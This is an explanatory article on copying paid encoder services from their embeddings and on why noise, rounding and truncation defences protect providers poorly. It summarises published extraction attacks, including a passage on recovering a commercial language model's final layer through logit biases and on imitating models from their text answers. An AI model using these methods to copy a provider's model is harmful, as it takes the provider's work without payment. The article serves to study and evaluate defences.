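# Why noise and rounding fail to protect the outputs of encoder services

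## What does an encoder service sell, and how is it copied?

An encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a good encoder puts similar inputs close together in that space. This makes embeddings useful for sorting images, searching documents and most other tasks that depend on judging similarity. Several companies rent out encoders over the internet. A customer sends an input, the company's server runs the encoder, and the customer gets the embedding back for a fee. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, call this business "encoder as a service", or encoder service for short.

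But every reply is also an example of what the encoder does. Someone who buys enough replies can train a substitute on them and stop paying, or sell the substitute. As one remedy, researchers have tried blurring the embeddings before they leave the server, by adding noise, rounding off digits or deleting the smaller numbers. But the provider can't easily tell a copier from a customer, so both get the same blurred embeddings, and the blurring may well ruin them for customers before it is strong enough to spoil the copy.

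### One image, 512 numbers

A colour photograph of a traffic sign, 32 pixels on each side, consists of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. Hardly any of them means much alone, and most change if the sign shifts slightly to the left. A small encoder turns them into 512 numbers that depend less on such incidental details. That size is realistic for research. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) uses 512-number encoders in some experiments, as do Liu and colleagues. Commercial embeddings can be longer. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* offers lengths from 128 to 3,072.

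Suppose a customer has 39,209 labelled photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign and wants software that tells the signs apart. (These figures match GTSRB, a public dataset often used in this literature.) The customer sends every photograph to the service, stores the embeddings, and trains a small downstream classifier that takes in the 512 numbers of an embedding and outputs 43 scores, one per kind of sign. Recognising signs is called the downstream task. The simplest such classifier has one weight for each pairing of a number with a sign, plus one constant per sign, which makes 22,059 adjustable values, while the encoder behind the service might have 11 million. The encoder stays frozen, and the customer never sees inside it. Each new photograph must go through the service before the classifier can label it, so the customer keeps paying after training ends.

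The provider has already done the expensive work of training the encoder. Companies train encoders largely by self-supervised learning, on unlabelled data. In contrastive learning, a common version, the trainer makes two altered copies of each image, for example by flipping it or turning it grey, and adjusts the network until both copies get similar vectors and different images get dissimilar ones. Training still takes a lot of computing, even without labelling. OpenAI trained its CLIP encoder on 400 million pairs of images and captions, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours.

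### Copying as regression

Regression means fitting a model so that it predicts numbers, and copying an encoder is regression with a vector as the thing to predict. The copier gathers some images, which need no labels, sends each one to the service and stores the vector that comes back. Then the copier takes a fresh neural network, the surrogate encoder, runs the same images through it, and adjusts it until its outputs match the stored vectors. The usual measure of the mismatch is the mean-squared-error loss:

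$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert T(x_i) - S(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the copier's images, $T(x_i)$ is the vector that the service returned for image $i$, and $S(x_i)$ is the surrogate's vector for the same image. To compute it, subtract one vector from the other, square each difference, add up the squares, and average over the images. With two coordinates in place of 512, a service vector of (0.2, −0.5) and a surrogate vector of (0.1, −0.1) give 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Training changes the surrogate's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that makes $L$ smaller. (Liu and colleagues average the distance itself, unsquared.)

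If the loss were zero on every possible image, the two encoders would be interchangeable. But the copier can only check the $N$ images sent to the service, and has to hope that the encoders also agree on the rest.

Copying an encoder doesn't require much inside knowledge. Liu and colleagues used photographs from one image collection to copy encoders trained on three others, and their surrogate had a different network design from the provider's. They also found a way to use fewer queries. A contrastively trained encoder gives nearly the same vector to an image and to an altered version of it, because it was trained to do so. The copier can therefore buy the vector for one image, make many altered versions of that image, and train the surrogate to return the same vector for all of them.

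Liu and colleagues used 2,500 queries to copy an encoder trained on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs of everyday objects. A traffic-sign classifier built on the surrogate reached 79.17% accuracy. Also querying the service for every altered copy took 252,500 queries and gave 79.11%. Training without the altered copies gave 51.50%. Training an encoder on the same 2,500 images by contrastive learning, without querying the service, gave 71.40%, so the queries added only about eight points.

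Some copiers use a contrastive loss instead, which falls when the surrogate's vector is close to the service's vector for the same image and far from the vectors of different images. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, reported 71.4% accuracy with a contrastive attack in one setting, against 45.7% for the mean-squared-error attack, but the contrastive attack also used altered copies of the images and the other did not. For text, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, found that a simpler loss, which only lines up the directions of the two vectors, did better than a contrastive loss at both contrastive settings they tried. They didn't tune the contrastive loss carefully, so better tuning might change the result.

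### How good is the copy?

Customers buy embeddings to use in other models, such as classifiers, so researchers judge an encoder by how well those models perform. They commonly use two measurements. Customer accuracy is the share of test examples that a downstream classifier gets right when the customer trains and runs it on vectors from the service. Copy accuracy is the same share for a classifier trained and run on vectors from the surrogate encoder. (Liu and colleagues call these "target accuracy" and "stolen accuracy".) If the two are close on many tasks, the copy can substitute for the original.

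The best-known demonstration on a commercial product dates from 2022. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, was selling access to a general-purpose image encoder at $3.20 per 1,000 queries. It kept the encoder's design, training data and underlying method secret. Liu and colleagues paid $16 to query the service with 5,000 images chosen at random from STL10, a public collection. Training the surrogate took about six minutes on a single graphics processor. They then built classifiers for four downstream tasks, once on Clarifai's vectors and once on the surrogate's.

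| Downstream task | Customer accuracy | Copy accuracy | Copy as share of customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.39% | 97.04% | 100% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 89.57% | 88.15% | 98% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 67.21% | 68.42% | 102% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 61.00% | 58.16% | 95% |

Training and testing the four classifiers through the service cost Liu and colleagues $931.60, the price of sending in all 291,128 images of the four collections. Neither this sum nor the $16 for a copy reflects what Clarifai spent on building the encoder, which isn't public. A customer with these four jobs would have had an incentive to copy the encoder, because they could have paid $16 for the copy and run the remaining images on their own computers. Liu and colleagues told Clarifai about the weakness.

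The table shows that the copy clearly works on these tasks. But the tasks are easy, or at least small, and Clarifai's encoder wasn't very good at the hardest of them, traffic signs. A classifier using it reached 61.00% accuracy there, whereas one using a small encoder that Liu and colleagues had trained on 50,000 CIFAR10 images reached 80.67%, with smaller pictures. Matching Clarifai's general-purpose encoder on this task is therefore less impressive than matching it on a task it does well.

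Copies fall further behind the original on harder tasks. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250,000 queries to copy an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The copy scored 90.2% on clothing, against the original's 91.9%, but only 57.0% against 71.45% on CIFAR100, which has a hundred kinds of object. The figure of "95% of the original for $16" comes from four tests of one encoder, so a provider shouldn't assume it holds in general.

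The Clarifai case is old, and most companies selling embeddings in 2026 sell something broader. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) lists Google, Amazon and ByteDance among the companies that offer leading models for text and images only through a paid interface, while Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA publish the weights of theirs, so there is no need to steal them. Cohere's *Embed 5* went on sale on 30 September 2026, with a cheaper tier at $0.08 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Microsoft followed on 17 November with its own model, which *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1* (Modi, 2026) compares with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

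That OpenAI model is one of two that Tamber and colleagues had already copied, the other being an earlier Cohere model. They bought vectors for about 8.7 million search queries and passages from the web, at an estimated $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Including rented processor time, each copy cost under $300. The copies did well, but not as well as the originals, on a broad set of search tests outside the copies' training material. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how well the top ten results were ranked, the OpenAI model averaged 52.5 and its copy 46.7, while the Cohere model averaged 52.8 and its copy 47.1. On searches like those in the training material, the Cohere copy matched the original.

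These search results are few but important, because Cohere and Microsoft both advertise their new models mainly for finding documents. A search tool also compares embeddings directly, without a classifier that could learn to compensate for their flaws. Most research on copying and on defences against it measures image classification.

### Blurring the vectors

A provider who wants to stop the copying, and not merely prove it afterwards with a hidden watermark, has to interfere while the copier is still collecting replies. One way is to change the replies. Any such change is a perturbation defence, and there are four standard kinds:

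- Random noise: the service adds a random number to each coordinate, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.
- Rounding, or quantization: the service keeps only a limited number of digits or levels for each coordinate, so that 0.0123 becomes 0.01 at two decimals.
- Top-k truncation: the service keeps the k coordinates that are largest in size, ignoring the sign, and sets the others to zero.
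- Poisoning: the service adds a perturbation that it has computed to do as much damage as possible to the training of a surrogate, within a limit on how far the vector may move.

With all four, the customer's classifier must be trained and run on the altered vectors, so copy accuracy alone is almost useless for judging a defence. Suppose a blur lowers copy accuracy from 79% to 55% but also lowers customer accuracy from 80% to 50%. The provider has then protected a product that nobody would want to buy. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) states that a defence of this sort must prevent stealing and also keep the vectors useful to legitimate users. It therefore works only if copy accuracy falls much further than customer accuracy.

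A defence only has to reduce copy accuracy to what the copier could reach without the service. The copier still has the images and can train an encoder on them alone, which gave 71.40% in the CIFAR10 experiment. A defence that cut copy accuracy from 79% to about 71% would therefore have removed the whole benefit of using the service. This makes the provider's job somewhat easier than it looks from the raw percentages, provided that customers lose only a point or two of accuracy.

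All four methods were proposed for classifier services before anyone tried them on encoders. In a classifier service, the provider runs the finished classifier and returns a confidence score for each class, such as 90% for a stop sign and 7% for a speed limit. Researchers had proposed adding noise to those scores, rounding them, reporting only the top few, or poisoning them. Some of this work originally had aims other than preventing copying. Top-k truncation of scores, for instance, started as a defence against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Liu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues applied the methods to embeddings, coordinate by coordinate. A classifier service can also withhold the scores and return only the name of the winning class, but an encoder service can't do this because an embedding has no winning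 class.

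## Why does returning only the label help a classifier service?

A classifier service can withhold most of what its model computes and still sell what many customers want. Suppose the service sorts photographs into ten kinds of object. For each photograph, the model computes ten scores that add up to one. The provider can return all ten scores to many decimal places, give less detail by rounding them or reporting only the top two or three, or return only the label, such as "truck". Researchers call this last option label-only output or the hard-label setting.

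Returning only the label removes most of the training signal for anyone trying to copy the classifier from its outputs. It doesn't affect a customer who sorts photographs into folders, because that customer uses only the winning class and not the scores.

Returning only the label makes the service less useful to some customers. A bank that screens payments for fraud may want to block a payment scored 95% likely to be fraudulent and send one scored 60% to an employee, but it can't tell the two apart if both are just labeled "fraud". Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, accept that honest applications may need scores, though perhaps only rough ones.

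### 3.3 bits against 16,384

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Naming one of ten classes takes at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. An embedding of 512 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, takes 16,384 bits.

| Reply to one image | Most bits it can hold |
|---|---|
| Label, one of ten classes | 3.3 |
| Ten scores, rounded to two decimals | 67 |
| Ten scores at 32 bits each | 320 |
| Embedding, 512 numbers at 32 bits each | 16,384 |

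The embedding is nearly 5,000 times as large as the label, but these sizes are only upper limits on what a copier can learn from a reply, because they count how many different replies are possible. If the copier could have guessed "truck" from the photograph, the label adds almost nothing. The last digits of an embedding's coordinates also add almost nothing, and many coordinates are correlated, so the copier could estimate some of them well from the others. The copier of an encoder also has more to learn, since its surrogate has to get 512 numbers roughly right, while a copied classifier only has to pick the right class.

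Experiments that compare how easily encoders and classifiers can be copied find differences much smaller than a factor of 5,000, and these differences depend a lot on the set-up.

### The winning class has a margin

Size isn't the only difference. A classifier's output also has a part that the provider can protect from its own blurring.

The top class stays the same if the provider changes every score by less than $(p_1 - p_2)/2$, half the gap between the highest score $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$. If the scores are 0.90 for a truck and 0.07 for a bus, the gap is 0.83, so each score can move by up to 0.41 without changing the label. The provider can check this before sending the reply, so it can distort the scores heavily, or even poison them on purpose, without changing any customer's label. Label-only output is the extreme case, since it removes everything except the top class.

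Now take an embedding $v$. A customer's downstream classifier gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot v + b_c$, where the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ come from the customer's own training. If the provider adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the vector, the gap between the top two classes changes by

$$(w_1 - w_2) \cdot \delta$$

and the label flips if this change is large enough to reverse the gap. The provider knows $\delta$ but doesn't know the weights, and every customer has different ones. Setting the third coordinate to zero does no harm to a customer whose classifier ignores it, and it may ruin the product for a customer whose classifier leans on it.

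Downstream classifiers also have gaps between their classes, so a small enough change to an embedding doesn't affect most of their labels. But the provider can't see those gaps, so it can't promise any customer that the results will stay the same. A customer who uses embeddings for search has no classes, only distances, and the distances to the best document and the next one may differ very little.

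### What Tramèr and colleagues measured

The clearest measurements of how much hiding scores helps come from small models. Tramèr and colleagues copied several kinds of classifier, first using full scores and then using only labels, and counted the queries needed in each case.

Their simplest target was logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

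$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

A copier who sees $p$ can compute $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $w \cdot x + \beta$. Since the copier chose $x$, each reply gives one linear equation in the unknowns $w$ and $\beta$. A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ replies are enough to solve for them and recover the model almost perfectly. The attack took 41 queries on average and never more than 113.

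A label shows only whether $w \cdot x + \beta$ is above zero. The copier can still find the boundary by taking one input on each side of it, querying the midpoint, and repeating this on the half where the label changes. Each query halves the distance, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of what it was. An older attack by Lowd and Meek works this way and needed about 2,050 queries on average for the same models, 50 times as many as the algebra. Tramèr and colleagues got an approximate copy with fewer queries by training a rough copy, querying the service on the inputs about which that copy was least certain, retraining, and repeating.

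The table gives average query counts. "Match" is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original chose the same class.

| Model to copy | Full scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% match | 827 queries, over 99% match |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% match | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% match |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% match | 108,200 queries, 99.16% match |

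Copying took 20 to 100 times as many queries when the scores were hidden, and two of the three label-only copies were slightly worse. Whether this deters anyone depends on the price. At the time, Google let model owners charge other users a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the neural network would cost about $2.70 to copy from scores and $54 from labels. Both sums are small, but a customer who needs fewer than 108,200 predictions would spend less by buying them than by copying the network from labels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a network from labels would save any money.

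Rounding did far less. BigML, one of the services they studied, already rounded its scores to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the equation-solving attack against models with several classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did much better than copying the model from labels. Rounding was more effective for decision trees, where the attack used each score to identify the branch that an input had followed. Rounding gave different branches the same score, and for most of the classification trees, three or four decimals were already coarse enough to seriously weaken the attack.

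The ratios in the table probably don't carry over to modern networks. In one experiment, the copier knew what type of model to solve for, and the neural network had only 2,225 adjustable values, while an ordinary image classifier has millions.

### Large image classifiers

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried the equation-solving approach on large image classifiers and got results no better than guessing. Their own attack is closer to the way people copy encoders. The copier sends the service many photographs, which can be unrelated to the service's task, stores the scores, and trains a network to reproduce them.

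One target recognised 256 kinds of everyday object with 78.8% accuracy. A copy trained on its responses to 60,000 photographs, chosen at random from a public collection, reached 75.4%. Orekondy and colleagues then repeated the attack with reduced outputs. The percentages below show each copy's accuracy relative to that of a copy trained on full scores.

| What the service returned | Copy's accuracy, relative to full scores |
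|---|---|
| Scores rounded to two decimals | 99% |
| Top five scores | 96% |
| Top two scores | 91% |
| Label only | 76% to 84% |

If the label-only ratio also holds at 60,000 queries, that copy would score somewhere between 57% and 63% instead of 75.4%. Orekondy and colleagues conclude that reducing the outputs has minimal impact on copying. That is fair for rounding but seems too strong for label-only replies, since few buyers would regard a 60% classifier as a substitute for a 79% one. But a copier can keep querying, and the top-two row shows how quickly the protection disappears once the provider returns even a small part of the scores.

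A copy learns much more from scores than from labels, partly because scores show what else an image resembles. Scores of 90% for truck and 7% for bus indicate that the photograph looks somewhat like a bus, whereas the label "truck" treats bus and banana as equally wrong. When Orekondy and colleagues trained a copy on the original's training photographs, but with the original's scores in place of the correct labels, the copy reached 82.6% accuracy, almost four points better than the original.

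Scores matter even more when the copier's photographs are off topic. A bird classifier has to label a picture of a kitchen as some bird, and that label is nearly meaningless. Its scores may still show that the kitchen looks a bit like several birds and nothing like the rest, which the copier can use.

The Knockoff Nets copier also had a large advantage because it started with a network trained on ImageNet. This gave it a decent encoder, so it only had to learn the 256 names from the replies. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a study of the same attack, lists the pretrained network among the attack's assumptions, along with a service that always returns the complete set of scores. Copying from labels could work much less well in a field where no good pretrained encoder is available.

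The basic result has held up. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) rebuilt the adaptive-query version of the attack and found that it performed similarly to the original. However, researchers still mostly study services that return scores. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets and a second attack that trains on returned scores. *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025), which proposes a defence for classifiers on phones and other small devices, also considers only copiers who see every score. It notes that label-only attacks exist, and it dismisses truncating the scores as ineffective against the best attackers. Its source on truncation is the Knockoff Nets paper, whose figures support that verdict much better for rounding than for returning only the label.

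### Embeddings against labels

Two teams have compared the outputs directly, by copying an encoder from its embeddings and then copying a classifier built on that same encoder.

Dziedzic and colleagues suspected that encoders are easier to copy than classifiers because each reply contains much more information. Their encoder was trained on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. To compare the two, they put a CIFAR10 classifier on top of the encoder and copied that classifier from its outputs. They then tested all the copies as encoders, on CIFAR10 and two other tasks.

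| | CIFAR10 | STL10 (objects) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Copy trained on embeddings | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Copy trained on classifier outputs, new final layer | 66.9% | 56.0% | 38.1% |
| Copy trained on classifier outputs, used as it was | 65.6% | 52.4% | 32.1% |

The embedding copy outperforms the label copy on every dataset, by 8.6 points on CIFAR10 and by 31.5 on house numbers. The house-number gap is larger partly because the classifier only sorted images into animals and vehicles, so its replies had no reason to contain anything about digits. A copier who wanted a digit reader would not have chosen that service. CIFAR10 is the fair comparison because it is the classifier's own task.

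The embedding copy also scored higher than the original on house numbers, 69.6% to 65.1%. The service alone can't account for this, and the training method seems to be responsible. The copy's three scores are identical to those of a run in which Dziedzic and colleagues used a contrastive loss. A copy trained with squared error on the same 9,000 queries reached the same 75.5% on CIFAR10 but only 58.8% on house numbers. About a third of the 31.5-point gap therefore depends on how the copier trained rather than on what the service returned.

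The paper also does not make clear whether the classifier's copier saw only labels. The text refers to labels, but the caption of the results mentions labels, posteriors (the scores) or logits (the raw numbers behind the scores). If the copier received scores, the comparison understates the protection that returning only labels gives.

Sha and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test images on which the copy and the original give the same answer. They also used an encoder and a classifier trained on CIFAR10. The figures come from their ordinary squared-error attack, not the contrastive attack they went on to propose.

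| Copier's images | Trained on embeddings | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, same as the original's | 0.785 | 0.712 |
| House numbers, unrelated | 0.507 | 0.192 |

With related images, the gap is about seven points, close to the 8.6 that Dziedzic and colleagues found on CIFAR10. Two teams got similar results with similar set-ups, which is some reason to trust the figure. The gap is very small for an output with nearly 5,000 times the capacity.

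Copying from labels almost stops working when the images are unrelated. Two models that answered at random would agree on about 10% of images if the ten classes were equally common, so 0.192 is not far above chance. As with the bird classifier and the kitchen, a house number gets the label "ship" or "frog" more or less by accident, but its embedding is still a meaningful point in the encoder's space. Copying from the classifier's full scores also works less well than copying from embeddings. With photographs from STL10, a copy trained on scores reached 35.9% accuracy, while one trained on embeddings reached 50.0%.

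However, the embedding copier had extra help, because Sha and colleagues trained a final layer on top of each copied encoder, using labelled images from the downstream task. A copier who trains directly on a classifier's labels doesn't get this extra training. This could matter a good deal in the house-number row, because the embedding copier eventually sees labelled animals and vehicles, while the label copier sees only digits. Dziedzic and colleagues controlled for this by giving the classifier's copy a new final layer as well. That added 1.3 points on CIFAR10 and 6.0 on house numbers, which explains only a small part of their gap. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between 0.507 and 0.192 comes from the extra training.

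The unfairness of these comparisons partly reflects a benefit to the provider, because returning only labels limits how many tasks a copier can take as well as how quickly it can copy them. A company that owns a good encoder but sells only CIFAR10 labels exposes a CIFAR10 classifier. If it sells the embeddings, it exposes an encoder that a copier can reuse for other tasks, such as classifying house numbers or clothing.

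### Copying from labels alone

Returning only the label does not make a service safe. The 2016 experiments copied small models almost perfectly from labels, though this took more queries. Other researchers have used methods from code-breaking to try to recover the exact weights of larger networks.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered nearly a million weights of a CIFAR10 classifier using only the labels it returned. The classifier had 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The best earlier label-only attack had managed networks with up to four neurons, and its computing time grew exponentially with the size of the network. In the new attack, both the number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially, or roughly as a fixed power of the network's size,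 which is far slower.

The attack exploits the shape of the boundary between classes. These networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when off and pass their input through unchanged when on. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function, so the boundary between two classes is flat. Where a neuron switches, the boundary bends. A copier can find a point on the boundary by binary search, follow the flat piece until it bends, and work out from the angles which weights caused the bend. The copier doesn't need scores, because labels are enough to locate the boundary.

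In principle, then, the labels contain everything about such a network's weights that affects its answers, so hiding the scores does not hide the model. This is a much stronger result than the Knockoff Nets experiments showed. The threat to a commercial service is less clear. The copier has to place inputs on the boundary very precisely, which is hard if the service accepts only ordinary image files, and the stream of nearly identical queries would look strange to anyone monitoring it. The network was also small by commercial standards and made of plain, fully connected layers. Someone who only wants a usable substitute would more likely send many photographs, as Orekondy and colleagues did.

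Other copiers don't need an accurate copy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that someone trying to evade a spam filter or an intrusion detector may be willing to pay for many queries, because the copy is only a tool for finding inputs that the original gets wrong. Other researchers showed at around the same time that a copy that matches the original about 80% of the time can be enough for this. Returning only the label therefore gives providers of these security products the least protection.

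### Language models as a middle case

A language-model service falls between a classifier service and an encoder service. At each step, the model scores every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, then picks one. Customers mostly want the text, which is a series of these picks, each like a classifier's label. But several services also returned scores for the few most likely tokens, and let customers make any token more or less likely by adding a bias to its score.

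Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used those two features to copy the last layer of some commercial models. That layer produces the scores by multiplying an internal vector, of a few thousand numbers at most in the models they attacked, by a large matrix. By adding a bias, the copier can push any token into the short list of most likely tokens and read its score. Repeating this for every token gives the full list of scores. Each full list is very long, but because it is computed from the shorter internal vector, the lists vary in only as many independent directions as the vector has numbers. After collecting enough lists, the copier can count those directions to find the vector's length, and can then recover the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates.

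Recovering the matrix cost under $20 for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues confirmed the length of the internal vector and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost under $2,000. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The companies could do this and still sell text. Some developers lost scores they had relied on, for instance to measure how sure a model was of its answer, but most customers of a chatbot or a writing tool never look at a score. A classifier service has the same defence, and it is just as incomplete. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also described slower versions of the attack that work without any scores if the copier can still bias the tokens. The copier raises the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the amount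 of bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the highest one.

The text itself is also worth copying. One token out of 100,000 can hold at most 16.6 bits, so a 500-token reply can hold up to 8,300 bits, about half the maximum for a 512-number embedding. Developers have often trained smaller models on the written answers of larger ones. Restricting the scores protected the model's last layer but did little to prevent that kind of imitation.

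Still, the scores were a by-product that the companies could restrict without touching the main product. An encoder service has no by-product to cut.

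## Why can a copy learn from noisy vectors while customers suffer from them?

When an encoder service adds random noise to its vectors, the copier and the customer get the same noisy vectors but use them differently. The copier trains a model to reproduce the vectors, and their errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. The customer uses a classifier to label each new photograph from its own noisy vector, so there are no other errors to cancel the error in that vector.

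### A perfect copy of a blurred service

Suppose a provider adds so much noise to its vectors that a customer's traffic-sign classifier gets 60% of signs right instead of 80%. Someone who copies the noisy service perfectly also gets 60%, and no longer has to pay for queries. The copy is as good as the product, so the noise hasn't protected it. Noise protects a service only if it interferes with copying the vectors more than it interferes with using them.

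Providers of language models have the same problem. The outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate, and *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between a provider and a copier. The provider may change the model's answers, within a limit on how far they drift from the originals. The copier, who has already collected the answers, may give some of them more weight in training, also within a limit. Let $v$ measure how much an answer helps the copier. The provider's best move is to multiply the probability of each answer by $e^{-\lambda v}$, which makes answers that help the copier rarer. The copier's best move is to multiply each answer's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, which partly reverses this. The two limits determine $\lambda$ and $\eta$. On two sets of mathematics problems, with the best earlier defences in place, copies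 trained selectively were about 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than copies trained evenly on the same answers.

*DistillGuard* (2026) reports that correct answers kept their value for training a copy when they were changed in ways that preserved their meaning. The paper presents this as an observation, not a proof, from one set-up in which the original and the copy came from the same model family.

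Both studies concern text, which a provider can reword with little harm to the reader. Noise on a vector nearly always makes it less useful to the customer, so the provider has to compare that harm with how much the noise degrades the copy.

### Noise on the copier's answers

Let $f(x)$ be the service's true vector for image $x$, $n$ the noise that the provider adds, and $g$ any surrogate encoder. The copier never sees $f(x)$, only $f(x)+n$. Expanding the square gives the surrogate's average error against the noisy vectors:

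$$E\lVert g(x)-(f(x)+n)\rVert^2 = E\lVert g(x)-f(x)\rVert^2 - 2E[(g(x)-f(x))\cdot n] + E\lVert n\rVert^2$$

If the noise averages zero and is independent of the image, the middle term is zero, because noise in one direction is as likely to line up with the surrogate's error as to oppose it. This leaves

$$E\lVert g(x)-(f(x)+n)\rVert^2 = E\lVert g(x)-f(x)\rVert^2 + E\lVert n\rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the surrogate with the lowest error against the noisy vectors also has the lowest error against the clean ones. The best possible surrogate is still $f$. With enough queries, the copier can train a surrogate whose outputs are closer to the clean vectors than the noisy ones the provider sells.

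The copier's training would look like a failure, though, because even a perfect copy would have a high loss. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each of 512 coordinates, a perfect copy's average loss is $E\lVert n\rVert^2 = 512$.

*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) used the same fact to train networks to remove noise from photographs without showing them any clean ones. Its 30-layer network was trained to predict one noisy version of an image from another. It could not predict the noise, so it learned to output the average, which is the clean image. It scored 31.61 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, against 31.63 for the same network trained on clean targets, and it learned just as quickly. *Zero-Shot Noise2Noise* (2023) proves the result by expanding the square, much as above. According to *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser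 Training* (2025), the trainer can replace each target with any random quantity that has the same average.

Photographs are a favourable case for learning from noisy data. The network of Lehtinen and colleagues used the same weights for every pixel, so one 256 by 256 image supplied over 65,000 noisy readings, whereas an embedding supplies a few hundred or a few thousand. Their training runs also had unlimited noisy examples, while a copier has to pay for each one.

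### How much noise stays in the copy

The equation above describes an average over unlimited queries. With only $N$ replies, the surrogate partly fits the noise by accident. The amount is easiest to calculate for a linear surrogate, which computes $p$ fixed features of an image and predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of them. The copier has $N$ noisy readings from which to estimate $p$ weights, or about $N/p$ readings per weight. Averaging $k$ independent readings divides the variance of their noise by $k$. If the provider's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance left in each coordinate of the copy is therefore about

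$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{N}$$

With 1,000 features and 50,000 queries, this variance is $0.02\sigma^2$, so the copy's noise has a standard deviation of about $0.14\sigma$, about a seventh of the noise the service added.

The formula understates the error of a copier with few queries. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that the exact error is $\sigma^2 p/(N-p-1)$ when the features are normally distributed. He also proves that no method can guarantee an error below $\sigma^2 p/(N-p+1)$, whatever the distribution of the features, unless the copier knows something about the weights in advance. Both expressions are close to $\sigma^2 p/N$ when $N$ is much larger than $p$, and they become very large as $N$ falls towards $p$.

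### Noise on the customer's inputs

For the customer, the noisy vector is an input. Take a customer who predicts a number, such as the price of a house, from a single coordinate of a photograph's embedding. Suppose the true relationship is a straight line with slope $\beta$, and the coordinate varies from photograph to photograph with variance $s^2$. If the provider adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the slope that the customer fits tends towards

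$$\beta\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

When the noise varies as much as the coordinate, the fitted slope is half the true slope, and more training data won't correct it. Statisticians call this regression dilution. If the same noise were on the prices instead, the customer would get the right slope on average. The copier avoids this bias because its inputs are clean images and the noise is on the vectors it learns to predict.

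Part of the variation in the customer's inputs is only noise, so the shrunken slope gives the best predictions from them. A customer who "corrected" it back to $\beta$ would predict worse. The noise harms the customer because each vector contains less information about the photograph. Even unlimited training data wouldn't fix this, since the customer still has to send each new photograph to the service, which returns a vector with new noise.

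### A worked example

Suppose a customer's classifier separates two kinds of sign by their position along one line through the embedding space. The class means are 4 apart, and each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best cut-off is halfway between the means, 2 from each. On clean vectors, the classifier mislabels 2.3% of each class, the share that lies more than 2 standard deviations from its own mean in the direction of the other class.

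The provider then adds noise with $\sigma = 1$. Variances add, so the spread grows from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The cut-off is now only 1.41 standard deviations away, and the customer's error rises to about 7.9%.

After 50,000 queries, a copier with 1,000 features is left with noise of about 0.14. This increases the spread to only 1.01, and a classifier built on the copy has an error of about 2.4%. The table gives results for other numbers of queries, calculated with Mourtada's exact formula.

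| Copier's queries | Noise left in the copy | Error of a classifier built on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 3.18 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 7.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 3.7% |
| 50,000 | 0.14 | 2.4% |

A copier who makes 2,000 queries gets exactly the same error as the customer, and one who makes 1,100 gets a much larger error, so noise protects a service against copiers limited to fewer than roughly two queries per feature. Beyond that point, the copy is more accurate than the service. This break-even point doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so the provider can't move it by adding more noise. Tripling the noise raises the customer's error to 26%, but raises the 50,000-query copy's error to only 3.3%.

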